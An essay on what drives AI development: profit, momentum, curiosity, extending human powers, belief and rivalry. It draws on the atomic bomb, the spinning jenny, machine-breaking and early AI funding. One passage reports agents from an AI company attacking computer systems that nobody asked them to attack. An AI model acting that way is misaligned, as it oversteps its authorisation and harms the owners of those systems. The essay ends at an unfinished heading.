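# What drives AI development: profit, curiosity, the wish to extend human powers, and whether it can be slowed

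## Six explanations and what each predicts about slowing down

Researchers have worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s, and observers have never agreed about why. Some say that companies build more capable machines for profit, or that states back them for the sake of growth. Others point to the momentum of technology itself, scientific curiosity, the old wish to extend human powers, a near-religious faith in AI, or rivalry between firms and between states. Historians and economists had much the same argument about factories and power grids long before AI became important. The answer bears on whether anyone can slow the work down, because each explanation implies what would have to change for it to slow.

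The present argument is mostly about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A model gets its abilities from training on data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer writes. Training takes a lot of computing power, or compute, supplied by many specialised chips in data centres. The first and usually largest stage is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage, so it is an obvious stage to delay if a company wants to slow down. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, did this in November 2026. *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA*, in the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation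 from November to January and continued with smaller research.

Ten months earlier, in January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that restraint of this sort could not go far. He called stopping AI or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable" and gave several different kinds of reasons. The recipe for AI is so simple, he wrote, that AI was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor. If one company holds back, others will build it nearly as fast, and if all the democracies hold back, authoritarian states will keep going. He added that there is so much money in AI that even mild rules are hard to pass.

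Each of those reasons points to a different policy. A government that thinks AI is inevitable can only prepare for it. One that blames rivalry will seek a treaty or, as Amodei proposed, keep advanced chips from autocracies so that democracies can build more carefully. One that blames money will turn to taxes, liability rules and other laws that change what is profitable. Lawmakers do act on such beliefs. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, where industry witnesses often described AI as unavoidable and Senator Richard Blumenthal concluded that no law to slow it would pass.

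By September Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he said he had changed his mind because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and because a swarm of agents from his competitor OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Neither cause is a change in financial incentives or competition. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still thought a full stop was infeasible and undesirable, but he asked for a law limiting the speed of AI development.

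### The researcher, the paymaster and the society

People disagree about what drives AI development partly because they are answering different questions. A researcher may do the work out of interest, ambition or fear, while the firm, ministry or army that pays her has its own reasons, which she may not share or know. Another question is why a society ends up with the technology, and the answer may not involve individual motives at all. The sociologist Robert Merton, quoted in *Merton's sociology of science* (Understanding Society, 2009), thought that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem. On that view, each investigator's motives hardly matter, but the discovery still depends on something drawing enough of them to the problem. Merton counted social needs among the causes,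 so funders and governments can influence whether this condition is met.

People building the same technology can have very different motives, as the atomic bomb shows. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme to build the bomb, because he feared that Germany would get one first and wanted the Allies to be able to deter Hitler from using it. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), he recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarking at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Rotblat wrote that among colleagues who had shared his worry about Germany, the most common reason for staying once that worry had gone was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. The result was a nuclear arms race between East and West, which the physicist Niels Bohr had already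 foreseen in talks with Rotblat at the project's laboratory in Los Alamos. Rotblat was writing forty years later and did not vouch for Groves's exact words, so the remark is weak evidence about American policy, though it is good evidence that a scientist and the general in charge could work on the same device for different ends.

AI has the same split. Amodei says he came to the field from biology in 2014, hoping AI would speed up the search for treatments. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why investors paid $81.3 billion (UA.News's figure) for shares when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026.

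### The six accounts

The **economic account** holds that people build machines because they expect economic gains. For a firm the gain is profit, and for a country it is growth in output, so a government may back a technology even if its makers never earn much from it. Hopes are high for both kinds of gain. Amodei writes of trillions of dollars a year, and Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that AI would raise world output by 7%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites that forecast among the reasons AI development continues.

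On the **momentum account**, a large technical system, once established, keeps developing because of sunk investment, skills, institutions and expectations. The idea comes from the historian Thomas Hughes, who wrote in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991) that an electric power system includes the university departments that train its engineers, the banks that finance it, its regulators and public opinion, along with the turbines and the grid. Many of the people involved have a stake in the system continuing. Similarly, Hughes found that few of the manufacturers whom the inventor Elmer Sperry approached would drop a product line in which they had sunk skill, knowledge and capital. *Momentum*, a Simon Fraser University text on the concept, notes that large systems also tend to absorb what they depend on, as when big companies buy up their small suppliers.

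According to The Frailest Thing's summary of *Does Technology Drive History?*, Hughes held that society shapes young systems, while mature ones come closer to what technological determinism describes. Technological determinism is the claim that technology develops in a largely fixed order whatever people choose. Early in the twentieth century, Hughes writes, greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and 49 types of supply system. Politics caused this, rather than any failing in British physics or engineering. Since 1882 Parliament had passed laws that tied supply to old local boundaries, because local governments wanted to keep control of it, and Londoners faced high costs as a result.

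Scholars have largely given up on pure determinism, but most politicians and engineers still talk as if it were true. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) finds this gap worrying. The scholarly objection also applies to AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that technology companies and entrepreneurs who had done well out of the dot-com era funded firms such as OpenAI. AI's development has therefore depended partly on who had money and what they wanted to do with it.

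In the **curiosity account**, the simplest of the six, researchers build intelligent machines because they want to know whether and how it can be done, as Rotblat's colleagues did with the atomic bomb. They can pursue that curiosity with very little money unless they need to run large experiments.

The **extension account** holds that people make tools to enlarge what human bodies and minds can do. Zimmerman (2026), a technology investor writing in Palladium Magazine, quotes the philosopher Ernst Kapp, who thought that a tool-maker recognises something of his own being in what he makes by hand. This account is in tension with the economic one. People who want greater powers want augmentation, where a machine helps them do a task. An employer who wants a smaller wage bill may prefer automation, where the machine does the task in a person's place. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson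 contend that the AI industry's incentives favour automation, according to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026).

On the **belief account**, people pursue AI as a mission or a destiny, with hopes that resemble religious ones. They usually hope for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines essays by Amodei and by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and finds in both a story of human progress in which AGI simply arrives, which obscures the choices of particular firms and investors. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) sees a related creed in effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement that promotes fast, unconstrained technological development as the way to solve the world's problems.

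Last, the **rivalry account** holds that each firm or state builds AI because it expects others to do so if it does not. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before others. Anyone with that aim will refuse limits on their own work and try to slow their competitors' work.

### What would slow the work

| Account | What would slow AI development | What one would see in a case |
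|---|---|---|
| Economic, for a firm | Expected profits fall, or chips, power or capital cost more | Firms cut spending although rivals remain and researchers want to go on |
| Economic, for a country | Expected growth shrinks, or costs such as lost jobs outweigh it | Governments withdraw support, even from profitable firms |
| Momentum | Early on, ordinary policy; later, only a large shock | Work continues after its original reason has gone |
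| Curiosity | Loss of money slows the work without ending it | Small groups carry on through lean years |
| Extension | Little stops it, but incentives can redirect it | Effort moves from one kind of tool to another |
| Belief | The belief loses standing with staff, funders or the public | Work thins out after failed predictions, though it could still pay |
| Rivalry | An agreement that each side can verify, or a rival that drops out or falls far behind | The leader eases off once the threat has gone |

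The profit and growth motives can diverge. A crash in AI shares would be a severe test of the profit explanation, but a government that wanted growth might fund development, which would then slow less than the crash alone would lead one to expect.

The momentum prediction is the hardest to test. Unless someone says beforehand how large a shock would be enough, the momentum account fits every outcome, because anyone can call a shock large after it has worked. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting ask how mature large technical systems evolve or decline after gaining momentum, and whether such systems really develop in neat phases.

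*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models rivalry formally. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, choose between racing to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and pausing. Each weighs the advantage of winning against the harm of losing control of what it builds. When the winner's advantage shrinks, a smaller fear of catastrophe is enough to make a mutual pause stable. Certainty that superintelligence is possible makes a pause harder to sustain, because the laggard grows desperate and the frontrunner self-confident. Moderate doubt makes pausing rational under a wider range of conditions, because neither state can be sure there is a race to win. These results follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence of how Washington or Beijing would behave. They do suggest that rivals might slow down because the prize looks smaller or less certain, even without a treaty or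 either side dropping out.

Fear of accidents moved Amodei in September, but it has no row of its own because people don't build machines out of fear that they will go wrong. Several of the explanations allow for this fear to slow development. A firm may expect lawsuits and lost customers, and a state in the race model may come to prefer a pause. A slowdown after an accident is therefore little help in deciding which explanation is right.

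The accounts also depend on one another. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the belief that AI will transform society creates pressure to develop it first. If so, a loss of faith in AGI would also weaken the rivalry, and an observer could easily attribute any resulting slowdown to the wrong cause.

### When the money, the rival or the belief goes away

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* cites technical feasibility, scientific progress, profit and the race with China to explain why companies kept pursuing AGI after a March 2023 open letter called for a pause. All four were present throughout, so the list can't show which had the most influence.

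A case is informative when one of the things sustaining the work disappears and the others stay. The relevant questions are what started the work, what paid for it, what slowed it, and what happened in the months after the money, the rival or the belief was gone. Toward the end of 1944, it became evident that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. If the German threat had been all that sustained the work at Los Alamos, the work should have wound down, but the scientists who stayed finished the bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, a tribute in *Science*, calls him the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds at that point.

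That result rules out fewer explanations than it seems to. Rivalry with Germany cannot explain the last stretch, but Groves, if Rotblat remembered him rightly, had another rival in mind all along. The war with Japan was also still going on, and some of the scientists who stayed told Rotblat that ending it quickly would save American lives. Others feared for their careers, which looks more like momentum. The government never withdrew the money, so the case cannot show how far curiosity would have gone without it. One case is seldom enough to decide between the explanations, and a second is most useful if the project in it lost a different source of support.

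A supposed rival can also be enough to start a race. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written chiefly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible and that Germany was interested in uranium. Technology and Society recounts that the warning led to the Manhattan Project, but that Germany never mounted a sustained effort. An observer therefore has to find out when the people in charge stopped believing in the rival, which may be years after the rival gave up.

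People's stated motives are weak evidence of why they acted. When Rotblat left Los Alamos, the intelligence chief there insisted that he tell nobody why, and they settled on the cover story that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. People can also be unaware of their real motives, which Friedrich Engels called false consciousness in an 1893 letter.

Companies also have to explain a delay to several audiences. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Anthropic's delay, notes that the company had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in its stock-market filing of October 2026. The filing listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow the company's gains relative to competitors. Amodei's essay a month later presented it as a step toward safer AI. Both descriptions can be true, since a pause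 can protect the models and also lose the firm its lead. The filing is better evidence that a delay happened, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Neither document shows what the delay was for, and nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date.

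## The spinning jenny: machines as an answer to high wages

People's stated motives matter less when we can calculate whether a machine paid for itself. Economic historians have tried this most thoroughly with the spinning jenny, a hand-powered frame that let one person spin many cotton threads at once instead of the single thread a spinning wheel made. James Hargreaves, an illiterate weaver from Lancashire in north-west England, built the first successful one in the mid-1760s. By 1788 Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies. France, whose cotton industry was more than half the size of Britain's, had about 900 in 1790.

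On the economic account, prices explain the gap. Spinners in Britain bought jennies because labour there was expensive and machines were cheap, and inventors only perfect a machine if somebody will use it. Economists call this second idea induced innovation, meaning that prices steer invention, so expensive labour leads to labour-saving machines. The British economist John Hicks proposed it in *The Theory of Wages* in 1932.

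### When a machine pays

A machine is worth buying if the labour it saves in a year, multiplied by the wage, exceeds the yearly cost of owning it. That cost consists of capital (the interest on the purchase price plus the share of the machine that wears out each year) and upkeep.

Suppose a machine costs 600 coins, lasts ten years and needs 30 coins of repairs a year. Interest at 5% adds 30 coins a year and wear adds 60, so the machine costs its owner 120 coins a year. It saves 60 days of work a year. In a country where a day's work costs 3 coins, that saves 180 coins, and the owner gains 60. If a day's work costs 1 coin, the machine saves only 60 coins, and the owner loses 60. The owner breaks even at a wage of 2 coins a day.

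The machine might be cheaper in the low-wage country, because low-paid workers would build it. But even at two-thirds of the price, with repairs cheaper in proportion, it would cost 80 coins a year and save only 60.

### Allen's sums for England, France and India

The economic historian Robert Allen, in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (2007), applied this rule to a small jenny that a woman might buy to use at home. In England it cost about 70 shillings, or 840 pence, while a spinning wheel seldom cost more than one shilling. A spinner earned 6¼ pence for a full day. Allen assumed that she spun the equivalent of 100 full days a year, 40% of full time, and that the jenny tripled her hourly output. She could then make the same yarn in 33 days, saving 67 days' labour worth 417 pence. After 84 pence for upkeep, she would gain 333 pence a year for ten years, a return of 38% a year on the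 purchase.

A French spinner earned 9 sous a day and would have paid 2,800 sous for a jenny. It would have saved her 600 sous of labour a year and cost 280 in upkeep. Over ten years that was a return of 2.5%, when other investments earned about 15%. Allen calculated a return of −5.2% for India, though he warned that he had estimated both the price of a jenny and women's wages there from other figures.

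Several of the inputs to Allen's calculation are guesses. He took the upkeep cost, for example, from a hand-operated spinning machine that India's government promoted in the 1950s. He therefore recalculated the returns with the jenny doubling, tripling or quadrupling output and with women working shorter or longer hours. The English return fell below 15% in one of the nine cases, and the French return reached 15% in one.

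The French knew about the jenny, so ignorance can't explain why so few of them used it. John Holker, an English exile who served the French government as an inspector of manufactures, sent his son to Lancashire in 1771 to get a jenny, and workshops in Normandy copied it. The government promoted the machine, but almost only state-aided factories used it.

Allen then reasons from where the jenny was used to where it was invented. The idea was simple, and the expense was in making it work, which took Hargreaves about three years while Robert Peel, a small farmer and cloth merchant, supported him. Allen estimates that the whole cost was no more than £500, which was worth spending in England but would have been wasted in France. The Dutch Republic also had high wages but no cotton industry, so nobody there had a reason to spend the money either.

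Allen's argument holds even when the inventor isn't seeking profit. Samuel Crompton, who combined the jenny with another machine to make the spinning mule, took out no patent and gave it to the trade. For Allen, the important point is that people found the mule useful. The French state paid for an automatic loom by Jacques de Vaucanson and a steam tractor by Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot. Both were ingenious, but neither found a commercial use, because at French prices they did not save enough money. Curiosity or official ambition can evidently get a machine built before it is profitable, but it is harder to get thousands of households to buy one.

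### Would she stop after 33 days?

In *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011) questioned Allen's assumption that a spinner who bought a jenny would use it for only 33 days a year and leave it idle for the rest. A poor woman paid by how much she spun would surely have kept spinning or rented the machine to a neighbour. When they assumed instead that she still worked 100 days a year and tripled her output, the jenny was highly profitable in both Britain and France.

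| Assumption | England | France | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same yarn, fewer days (Allen) | 38% | 2.5% | −5.2% |
| Same days, more yarn (Gragnolati and colleagues) | 138.8% | 53.5% | not calculated |

English spinners would still have gained more than French ones. But the French return of 53.5% is far above the 15% available from other investments, so prices alone no longer explain why the French did not buy the jenny.

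Allen had two replies. In *The Spinning Jenny* (2011) he suggested that a spinner probably had a target level of consumption and would work only until she reached it, which is hard to believe of women as poor as most spinners were. His better reply was that spinning was only one step in making yarn. Workers also had to clean the cotton and card it (comb the fibres into a loose strand) before spinning, and wind the yarn afterwards. By Allen's figures, a pound of yarn took 2.07 days of work by hand, of which spinning was only 1 day, and the jenny saved no labour on the other steps. In *Spinning their Wheels* (2018), Allen granted that his critics' scenario was the more realistic one, but said that once he counted the other steps, the jenny was again profitable in England and not in France.

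A rough calculation supports him. If the 100 days have to cover every step and prices are unchanged, the return is about 22% in England, and the French buyer loses money. In that case the jenny runs for only about 24 days a year, because the spinner spends most of her time carding. If she could buy carded cotton, the return would rise back towards the higher figures in the table. So the French result depends on whether a village spinner could find enough carders, and neither side's calculations show whether she could.

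The critics also explain the jenny economically, but they give wages a smaller part. In *The Spinning Jenny and the Guillotine*, Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese argue that a labour-saving machine pays only if sales grow enough afterwards to cover its cost, and that for some time only England had a market that large.

### How well did spinners earn?

Allen's case also depends on English spinners having been expensive to employ. In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (2019), the economic historians Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider tested this with more than 2,500 observations from the late sixteenth to the early nineteenth century, drawn from account books, spinning schools and merchants' papers. Allen based his figures on a rule of thumb that a sturdy woman could spin a pound of yarn a day. Humphries and Schneider found that most spinners spun less than half of that, barely earned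 a living, and saw no sharp rise in pay in the mid-eighteenth century.

Allen objected that the records seldom show how many hours a woman worked, so low earnings might only mean part-time work. He had always assumed that most spinners worked 40% of full time. Many of the output figures also came from charity schemes and schools, which by design took in people who could not spin well. He also argued that the machine saved female labour, since women both spun on wheels and ran the first jennies, so the cheaper that labour was, the less reason there was to buy a jenny.

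In *Losing the Thread*, their rejoinder, Humphries and Schneider answer that hours mostly don't matter, because merchants paid by the pound and did not care whether a pound took one day or two. They are right that a merchant deciding whether to mechanise would look at the rate per pound. But low daily earnings don't imply a low rate, since a woman who spins half a pound a day for 4 pence costs as much per pound as one who spins a pound for 8. Humphries and Schneider collected 2,187 rates per pound and found no upward trend over the period and no jump around 1760, when one would expect a shortage of spinners to have pushed the price up.

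They also noticed a change in Allen's numbers. In 2015 he reported that spinners earned 12 pence a day in the early 1770s, a peak that coincided with the great spinning inventions. He left that figure out of his 2018 graph, and without it his series is flat from 1750 to 1779.

This seriously weakens the claim that rising wages prompted the invention when it happened. It weakens the comparison with France less, because nobody has assembled matching records of what French merchants actually paid, and low English pay could still have been high by French standards. Allen also points to evidence from outside spinning that English workers were relatively well off. Wheat's share of the grain in English bread rose from 20% in 1688 to 62.5% in 1764, and eighteenth-century Englishmen were taller than most other Europeans.

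### A culture of improvement

The economic historian Joel Mokyr looks for the answer in the supply of inventors. He argues that an "Industrial Enlightenment" spread useful knowledge through printed descriptions of technical processes and through societies where manufacturers met scientists. *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came* describes the disagreement in terms of a market for inventions, with Mokyr emphasising supply and Allen emphasising demand.

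Hargreaves fits Mokyr's argument poorly. He could not read, he had no scientific friends, and his backer was a merchant of about his own social standing. Allen goes further and suggests that England's enthusiasm for mechanical things arose because machines were profitable there.

Mokyr's side now has better evidence than the biographies of inventors. In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) compared the growth of English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s. Industry grew fastest in counties that began with low wages and plenty of mechanical skill, especially in metalworking. Literacy, banks and nearness to coal explained little. This does not refute Allen's comparison between countries, because a textile owner choosing a site within England would prefer low wages, and even a low-wage English county may have paid more than Normandy. It does show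 that high local wages did not make English counties industrial, and that industry needed people nearby who could make and mend the machines.

### When workers suddenly become scarce

Eighteenth-century pay records will probably never settle whether high wages led to the spinning jenny. Economists have learned more from episodes in which labour became scarce for reasons unrelated to machines.

In *Fighting for Growth* (2023), Voth, Caprettini and Trew found that places in industrialising Britain that lost more men to the navy adopted more labour-saving machines. The navy took men more easily from places its warships could reach. The effect was larger where skilled craftsmen were plentiful, which fits Mokyr's explanation as well as Allen's.

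Another example is the Mississippi flood of 1927, which covered about 26,000 square miles. Many black farm workers left the flooded counties and never returned. Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu, in *When the Levee Breaks* (2014), compared those counties with similar nearby counties that had stayed dry. Over the following decades, landowners in the flooded counties invested more in machinery. They did so reluctantly, after trying to stop the workers from leaving. The machines already existed, but landowners bought them because they had lost their cheap labour.

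American farmers faced a similar loss at the end of 1964, when the United States closed the bracero programme and shut out almost half a million seasonal workers from Mexico. The government hoped that wages for American farm workers would rise. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel (2018) compared wages before and after the closure in states that had relied on braceros to different degrees. They found no detectable effect on the wages or employment of American workers, partly because farmers changed how they worked. A harvester that University of California researchers had been developing for years picked a few percent of California's processing tomatoes in 1964 and nearly all of them by the end of the decade.

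Both American cases are about the adoption of machines. *Demographics and Automation* (2022), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, also covers invention. An ageing country runs short of middle-aged workers, who do much of the manual work in factories. Across about 60 countries, differences in ageing account for roughly 35% of the variation in the adoption of industrial robots, and ageing countries also patent more automation technology. This evidence is weaker than a comparison of neighbouring counties because countries differ in many other ways. Acemoglu and Restrepo partly address this by using birth rates from decades earlier, which later robot purchases could not have influenced.

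These studies support the economic account better than the jenny does. They also suggest that trying to slow automation by protecting workers could backfire, because a policy that makes labour scarcer gives employers a reason to buy machines.

### What breaking machines achieved

Workers who stood to lose from the jenny tried to stop it. Neighbours broke into Hargreaves's house and smashed his machine and much of his furniture. In 1768 he moved to premises that Peel had paid for, and a mob destroyed the jennies there too. He then went to Nottingham, where he found new backers and opened a mill. Riots and arson followed the jenny as it spread through the north-west, but within about twenty years it had displaced most hand spinning of cotton. The workers' fear was well founded. Allen calls the hand spinners the first case of mass technological unemployment and counts their lost income as a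 major cause of rural poverty. The jenny reached parts of eastern England late, and *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, describes riots at Bury in Suffolk in 1816 that seem to have been partly against it.

The Luddites, textile workers who attacked machines between 1811 and 1816, fared no better in the long run. In Nottinghamshire they objected mainly to employers using old knitting frames to make shoddy goods at reduced rates, rather than to new machinery, and some employers did raise pay for a while. In Yorkshire they attacked the shearing frame, which did the work of the skilled men who finished woollen cloth. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent some 12,000 troops to the affected counties, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men. Within a generation the Yorkshire finishers' trade had disappeared.

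Farm labourers in southern England had somewhat more success in 1830 and 1831, when they wrecked the threshing machines that took away the winter work many of them lived on. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in *Captain Swing* (1969), counted 387 machines destroyed. The courts hanged 19 people and sent hundreds to Australia. Yet farmers were slow to bring the machines back, and Hobsbawm and Rudé judged this the most effective machine-breaking of the century.

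The adoption rule suggests why. The southern counties had far more labourers than winter jobs, so wages were low and a threshing machine saved a farmer too little to justify the risk of a barn fire. Jennies in Lancashire brought a much larger gain, and a manufacturer who lost a few could replace them or move. Sabotage or protest can hold back a machine that barely pays, but has rarely worked against a very profitable one.

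### Can taxes slow automation or redirect it?

Governments can also use taxes to change whether a machine is worth buying. In the invented example above, a machine costs 120 coins a year and saves 60 days of work. At a wage of 1.6 coins a day, it saves only 96 coins and isn't worth buying. If the government taxes labour at 30% and leaves the machine untaxed, a day's work costs the employer 2.08 coins and the saving rises to about 125. The employer then buys the machine, even though it costs more than the pre-tax wages it saves.

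*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the United States taxes labour more heavily than machines. The effective tax rate on labour is between 25.5% and 33.5%. The rate on equipment and software was about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax reform, mainly because firms can write off such purchases quickly. In the paper's model, moving to the best set of taxes would raise employment by about 4%. This figure is less certain than the gap between the tax rates because it depends on how easily the model lets machines replace people.

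In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo say they think the AI industry has tilted too far towards automation, partly because of the tax gap. They worry most about "so-so technologies", such as automated telephone menus, which are just good enough to replace a person but add very little to output. These technologies save firms only a little money, so a modest change in tax could stop firms from adopting them.

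Redirecting AI this way is harder than the argument implies. A tax office can tell a wage from a machine, but it can't easily tell a program that replaces a clerk from one that helps her, and often the same program replaces clerks in one office and helps them in another. A higher tax on all software would hit both uses. Tax also does little to slow investment in anything expected to be hugely profitable, as investors plainly expect the largest AI models to be. A few points of tax can determine whether a machine that returns 16% is worth buying, but they make little difference to one that returns 100%.

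## AI research from Dartmouth to deep learning: curiosity on other people's money

A spinning jenny could repay its English buyer within about three years, but artificial intelligence earned its backers very little for decades. Curiosity therefore explains how the field began better than the hope of profit does, though somebody else nearly always paid for the researchers' salaries and computers.

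### A summer at Dartmouth

In 1955 four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, to pay for ten people to study thinking machines for two months at Dartmouth College. John McCarthy taught mathematics there, Marvin Minsky was a young mathematician at Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester managed research at IBM, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had founded information theory. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave the field its name and a conjecture to work from, that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" can in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it.

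The conjecture is about what is possible, and the four men gave scientific reasons for studying it. Rochester wanted to know how a machine could show originality, a problem he had worked on now and then for about five years. Minsky hoped to design a machine that would build a model of its surroundings and try out solutions in the model before acting. McCarthy wanted to study how language helps people think, and Shannon planned to develop simple models of the brain and simple environments for them to adapt to. None of them promised a product, a saving in wages or a weapon. One of the summer's seven topics was machines that improve themselves, the prospect that alarmed Amodei in 2026.

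Applicants write for whoever might pay, and Robert Morison, the official who dealt with them, directed the foundation's biological and medical research and was likely to care more about brains than about products. The work's effect on the researchers' careers is better evidence of their motives. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), a recollection in the SAILDART archive, McCarthy wrote that IBM put up with AI in the mid-1950s but became "intolerant" of it in 1959 and stayed so until about 1983. He thought Rochester's enthusiasm had probably harmed his career there. Rochester would have found another subject if he had cared only about promotion, and IBM would have encouraged him if it had expected AI to make money.

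The four asked for $13,500, mostly for the salaries of people whose employers would not support them, though the expenses they listed add up to only $13,000. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks. He called it "a modest gamble" and explained that his colleagues still found the new field hard to grasp. The meeting achieved little directly. *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, which draws on participants' notes, reports that only three people stayed the full eight weeks. McCarthy remembered no real joint work.

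The four also claimed that the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they had, "not lack of machine capacity". If they had been right, a few clever people might have built intelligent machines out of curiosity, with only small grants.

### Why the Pentagon paid

Most federal support for AI came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), later renamed DARPA, and other military offices, according to a history of computing research from the National Academies Press. The US Defense Department set up ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Everett's *A Protean Technology*, an article in the agency's anniversary publication, dates ARPA's work on AI from 1963, when J.C.R. Licklider funded Project MAC, a computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

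Licklider, a psychologist, ran ARPA's computing office from 1962. The Pentagon wanted commanders to get information quickly in a crisis, but most computer users then handed in punched cards and waited hours for an answer. Licklider had argued since 1960 that people and computers should work together in conversation. He saw that research on this could serve both generals and scientists, and he funded whole laboratories without asking for a particular weapon. He also backed Douglas Engelbart, who wanted computers to extend people's minds.

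Project MAC's first grant was about $2 million, more than 250 times what the Rockefeller Foundation had given Dartmouth seven years earlier. Most of it paid for work on letting many people share one computer, but Minsky's AI group also benefited. McCarthy moved to Stanford and started a laboratory there with ARPA money. The researchers largely chose their own problems, and the agency got better computers and a supply of trained people.

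This suited both sides until Congress asked what the armed forces were getting. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed an amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield that barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. It softened the wording a year later, but the agency's managers had already begun to favour projects with visible military uses.

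### Lighthill sorts AI by its motives

The same question came up in Britain in 1971. The Science Research Council, which paid for most university science, was getting more and more applications for AI research, and researchers at Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer, the DEC-10. The council's chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent two months on it, and the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) divided the field according to why people did the work.

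Category A was advanced automation, which aimed to replace people in specific tasks such as reading printed characters or translating. Category C used computers to build theories of the brain and nervous system. Category B was the bridge between them, which Lighthill also called Building Robots. Its machines imitated human abilities such as seeing, using language or solving puzzles, but did no useful job and usually worked in a tiny world such as a chessboard or a table of coloured blocks. Lighthill thought categories A and C each had a clear purpose and a respectable though disappointing record. Progress in B had been worse, and he doubted the reasons for doing it. He wondered, tentatively, whether the mostly male builders of robots were making up for being unable to give birth.

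His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that must choose among ten moves at every step faces 100 possible sequences after two steps and ten billion after ten, so a faster computer can search only a few steps further. Programs avoided this problem only when people gave them a lot of knowledge about the particular task, as they did with DENDRAL, which successfully worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory data. But a program that needs a human expert's knowledge for each new subject is far from the general intelligence described in the Dartmouth proposal.

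Category B is essentially the Dartmouth conjecture, and its defenders appealed to curiosity. Donald Michie, who led the Edinburgh work, wrote that the scientific goal was a systematic theory of intelligent processes wherever they occur (Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*). McCarthy objected that most AI researchers would not recognise their subject in the three categories. Lighthill's complaint about wild predictions was harder to answer, because he quoted letters in which respected scientists suggested that an all-purpose machine intelligence might arrive in the 1980s.

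Lighthill's inquiry was less independent than it looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found from Lighthill's papers that the council had steered him at the outset. He also traces the verdict to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. By that standard, research done to see whether something is possible will always be judged poorly. The episode therefore shows what happens when a funder stops accepting curiosity as a reason for research, but it is weaker evidence that the research had failed.

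The British government then ended support for AI at most universities, and confidence in the field took almost a decade to recover. A smaller group continued at Edinburgh, and Lighthill later claimed that his report had helped the group by sidelining Michie. Robert Kowalski had developed logic programming there, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer draws the conclusions. In 1977 David Warren and his colleagues finished a fast version of the logic language Prolog for the DEC-10, the type of machine whose purchase had been in dispute.

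American researchers lost funding at about the same time. In 1971 ARPA had begun a five-year programme on understanding speech, into which it put roughly $15 million. In 1976 a Carnegie Mellon system called Harpy understood sentences drawn from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and met the agency's targets. ARPA ended the programme anyway, because the systems were too slow and limited for military use. Speech research continued at IBM, and in 1982 James and Janet Baker, who had worked on the problem at Carnegie Mellon, founded a company to sell speech recognition.

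These outcomes fit the prediction that researchers driven by curiosity carry on in small groups when funding disappears. But AI researchers still had some support, since universities paid professors' salaries and trained students, and some firms saw a use for the results. Nobody has tested what AI researchers would do with no support at all.

### A race that ended without a treaty

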